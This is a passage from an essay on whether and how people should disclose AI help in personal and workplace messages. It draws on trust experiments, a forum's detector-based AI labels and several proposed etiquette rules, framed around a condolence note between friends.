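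Some participants missed the disclosure. When asked who had written the text, right after being told, about one in five people in the two AI groups answered wrong, and most of those thought a human had written it. Among people told that JT had written it alone, 4% answered wrong. The main analysis excluded participants who answered wrong, but Ana could overlook a disclosure too.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran, with more than 5,000 participants in total, as Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when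 the wording was gentler, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it.

That is hard to reconcile with JT's email, where help with presentation brought almost no penalty. One difference is that JT was only giving an opinion, while the professor and the designers were delivering work that others relied on them to do. The Arizona experiments also found a penalty among people who used AI often, whereas Nakano and colleagues found more tolerance among readers who knew more about it. Both can be true if familiarity reduces the penalty without removing it.

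In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann investigated why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources mentioning that she now screens job applicants with ChatGPT. The 76 who had concerns described the practice as unusual, thought she was taking the easy route, or found it insincere. A second experiment supported the explanation that AI use seems unusual, which makes the person seem less committed and less authentic, and this lowers trust.

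If so, part of the penalty should fade as AI use becomes ordinary. For a graded essay, most of the penalty might fade. But a condolence note is supposed to show commitment and sincerity, and Ana could still feel that these were missing even if everybody used a model.

### Owning up or getting caught

According to Ober, trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found the same for a public institution. They showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw a notice on each message that AI had generated or edited it. Others learned only afterward that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. (As far as the researchers knew, people had made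 all of the messages.)

Participants who found out afterward that AI had written the messages rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a 7-point scale, than those who had known from the start. But those told at the start found the messages a little less credible and learned less from them. Long and colleagues report that they retained 17% less information, which overstates the difference. The figure seems to come from the odds of answering a question correctly, and since participants got about 79% of the answers right, it amounts to roughly 3 percentage points.

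So getting caught reduces trust more than telling the recipient does, but it may never happen. Suppose Ana's trust in Ben would fall by 10 points if he told her and by 25 if she caught him. If he cares only about what she thinks of him, he does better to say nothing as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10/25, or 40%. For a single note, that chance is probably far lower.

Friends exchange many messages, though. If each one has a 5% chance of revealing that Ben used AI, the chance that at least one of ten will reveal it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single admission could cover the whole habit, so the more often Ben does this, the less sense it makes to hide it, even for selfish reasons. The husband whose wife discovered that ChatGPT had written months of his apologies had taken this risk repeatedly.

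Neither finding covers a sender who confesses late, because the CDC's secret came out in the news and Ober describes exposure by a third party. If Ben told Ana a month later without pressure, he might lose more than if he had told her at once, but probably less than if she had found the draft on his phone.

### What people read into "AI-generated"

A disclosure can also mislead. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total in the US and the UK. In the first, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was small, less than a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Unlike JT's readers, most of these people predicted that a label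 would make them more skeptical.

In the second experiment, some participants also read a definition of the label:

- A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label had no detectable effect with the first two definitions. With the third, it lowered the ratings about as much as it did without any definition, so people who see a label with no definition apparently assume that AI did everything.

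If Ben had a model check his spelling and then added "written with AI", Ana might conclude that the model had made up the drive to the coast. Before reading the disclosure, she would have correctly believed that the message came from Ben.

A single word doesn't seem enough to correct the assumption. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Altay and Gilardi's participants, by contrast, had read a full definition, answered a question about it, and then read it again.

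Longer notices can cause problems too. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a short paragraph. Only the paragraph lowered trust and made readers less willing to subscribe, yet about two-thirds said they preferred it. But the paragraph also revealed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, it listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, while the single line mentioned only an extra layer of editing. Readers may have been reacting to the longer list of AI uses.

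Labels don't always change what people believe, either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans with messages about public policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points, and that labels didn't change this effect even though most participants believed the labels. A label probably matters more for a sentence such as "I was heartbroken", which Ana can't check.

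### Stating the help or attaching the prompt

Senders could also show what they gave the model. Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, had eight pairs of people who knew each other write essays in a shared document. When one partner used AI, the other saw either nothing, a note reading "Generated by AI", the prompt with the original text, or the whole process live. All 16 participants ranked the prompt with the original text first or second and seeing nothing third or fourth. Most also ranked the note third or fourth. Sharing more didn't make the writers noticeably less comfortable.

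These partners were working on the same text, so seeing the prompts helped them follow each other's thinking. Ben's prompt would help Ana less. If he had AI rewrite his own draft, he could send her that draft instead, and a one-line prompt would be awful to receive.

For personal messages, a sentence describing what the model did is probably better. It needs to be specific enough that Ana doesn't assume the message was fully automated.

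| Level of help | What Ben could add | What Ana would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Nothing | Nothing she needs, since the message is his |
| Rewritten | "ChatGPT helped me with the wording." | The memory and the plan to call are his, but perhaps not "too proud" |
| Expanded from notes | "ChatGPT wrote this from my notes. The drive to the coast is from me." | Which part she can treat as his |
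| Generated from a one-line instruction | "I asked ChatGPT for a note and this is what it wrote." | He thought of her, but the rest tells her little about him |
| Passed on unread | "I haven't read this." | She can't rely on any of it |
| Sent by an agent | "Software wrote this. Ben hasn't seen your message." | He may not know that her father is dead |

The last three sentences are honest, but hardly anyone would send them to a grieving friend. If Ben is too embarrassed to add the accurate sentence, he would do better to change the message than to leave the sentence out.

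No experiment here tested such sentences between friends, but the Arizona results suggest that even a modest one would make Ana trust Ben somewhat less. He might accept that for a translated note, because without translation he couldn't tell her about the drive.

### A forum that stopped relying on its authors

Organizations can leave disclosure to the individual or require it from everyone, as Schilke and Reimann note in an essay for the University of Arizona. The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, at first required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post, but stopped relying on them to do so in July 2026.

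According to the EA Forum's policy (2026), some authors wrote unnecessary disclosures when they hadn't used AI or had used it only for research. Others used disclosure to recommend low-effort AI text, stating that they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

The moderators had already been checking posts privately with Pangram, the detector that did best in the tests described earlier, and found it "remarkably accurate". Now the forum runs it automatically and puts each post in one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that posts with a little AI text sometimes get no label. Authors can see the likely label by saving a draft, and can ask the moderators to review it.

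The forum's policy is looser than LessWrong's, which requires authors to mark AI-written passages within a post. The moderators didn't want a ban, since some writers find models very helpful. They also didn't want unrestricted use, with readers wasting time on posts that turn out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

Forum members disagreed about what the disclosures were for. One wanted to know whether a model had written the words, but didn't much mind if it had done the research. This member saw a forum as partly a place for "the mingling of our minds", and thought a post with somebody's name on it should be in that person's voice. Another objected that someone who restates an AI's mistakes in their own words has used it badly, while someone who checks every claim and reworks a model's sentences many times has used it well.

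The first member replied that readers can judge an argument and vote on it themselves, but can't tell whose words they are reading. That is a good reason to label the wording in particular, though readers can't check every fact in a post either.

A moderator hoped that both members would like the automatic labels, but a detector can help only the first member. It estimates how much of a message's wording came from a model, so a person who paraphrases an AI's mistakes gets no label, and the careful writer may get "Mostly AI-written".

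### Rules of etiquette

Most messages have no moderator, and people can annoy each other without breaking any rule. Bianca Wylie argues in *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime) that workplaces have trouble with AI because they lack shared norms for using it. Several writers have proposed such norms.

Martsinovich argues in *It's rude to show AI output to people* that senders may pass on AI text only if they have adopted it as their own or the recipient has explicitly agreed to receive it. Under this rule, writing "I asked ChatGPT and this is what it said" and pasting the answer is rude, although it deceives nobody. Offering to share the log of a useful chat is fine, because the other person can say no.

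The website *Stop Sloppypasta* uses "sloppypasta" to mean AI output that someone pastes "unread, unrefined, and unrequested". It describes three offenders. The Eager Beaver drops a chatbot's essay into a live discussion, and the OrAIcle answers a specific question with a generic list. Only the Ghostwriter hides anything, by presenting AI text as personal work. The site asks people to read, verify and shorten AI output before sharing it, and to disclose how they used AI. It also asks them to share output only on request, and to send a link instead of pasting a long text.

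"Meat proxy" is Niklas Gruhn's term for a person who blindly relays AI output to peers, though Frank Allenby had used it similarly some months earlier. Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, recommends reading, understanding and checking the output, then replying in your own words. He considers the rewriting decent evidence that you have done the other steps.

The satirical website *Don't paste the AI, please* tells senders that the person asking "has the same tools you do" and wanted the sender's own judgment. It says they can quote a useful part of a model's answer if they explain why it is useful, or they can admit that they have no strong opinion.

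The software engineer Sean Goedecke once thought the problem was passing off AI text as your own. In *Don't feed me AI slop*, he changes his mind because he also dislikes reading AI text that is clearly labeled. He objects when a colleague has a model expand "can u add caching" into three polite paragraphs, but he doesn't mind an undisclosed translation or a concise list of facts. His rule is that AI text should contain as much information per sentence as a competent person's writing would.

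These rules locate the wrong in different places, so they don't all treat the note to Ana in the same way.

| Rule | Main wrong | Ben's note from one line, if he read it |
|---|---|---|
| Martsinovich | An uninvited participant who wastes the reader's time | Fine if he truly adopted it |
| *Stop Sloppypasta* | Wasted time, plus deceit if the sender hides the AI | Not fine, because he checked and disclosed nothing |
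| "Meat proxy" | An uninvited participant, with a person as the go-between | Not fine, because the words aren't his |
| *Don't paste the AI, please* | An uninvited participant answering in the sender's place | Fine if he polished it |
| Goedecke | Wasted time | Not fine, because it is generic |

Deceit plays a surprisingly small part in these writers' arguments. Most of them are thinking of work, where a pasted essay can take an afternoon to check. Ana's complaint is hardly about wasted time, since the note takes fifteen seconds to read. Goedecke's rule would even permit a message from Ben's agent about the drive to the coast, because it would be short and full of detail. The amount of content per sentence doesn't explain why he thinks it is probably wrong to have a model write to your spouse, but the idea of an uninvited participant does.

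### Asking Ana, and asking a colleague

Martsinovich leaves open what counts as adoption or consent. Adoption is hard to rely on because people readily approve drafts that say more than they meant. Consent has the advantage of leaving the decision to the recipient.

But Ben can hardly ask Ana, in the week her father died, whether she would mind a note written by ChatGPT. She would have to answer an awkward question, and couldn't easily refuse without seeming to demand more effort from him. She would also learn that he would rather not write the note himself.

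They could settle it at a calmer time. If Ben's English is limited, he could ask once whether she minds him using a translator. Her answer would cover later messages, including this one, but only for translation. It wouldn't permit a model to invent a memory of her father, or an agent to reply in Ben's name. It also wouldn't clearly permit Ben to share part of their private conversation with a model by pasting in what she had told him about her father's last weeks to get a more fitting note.

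If Ana freely agreed to receive a generated note, Ben wouldn't be deceiving her or bringing in anyone she hadn't accepted. But she wouldn't learn from the note how he had taken the news.

Asking first is much easier at work. In an example from *Stop Sloppypasta*, someone asks why fewer people are opening the team's emails and mentions that the subject lines changed last month. A colleague pastes in a long list of common causes that ignores the change. The person who asked could have got that list from a model in seconds, and presumably asked her colleagues because one of them might know something about these particular emails.

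But she may not have the same tools. Reimann points out that some advanced AI services cost up to $200 a month, and a colleague might have connected a model to the mailing statistics while she had not. *Don't paste the AI, please* holds that a short human answer will always be worth more than a robot's, "even if the robot is right". That may be true when she wants an opinion, but not when she needs to know what went wrong with the emails.

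The colleague could write, "No idea, but Claude found something odd in the figures for March. Do you want it?" The recipient can refuse without hurting anyone's feelings. If she accepts, she knows to check the answer against the figures, because it came from a model and her colleague can't vouch for it.
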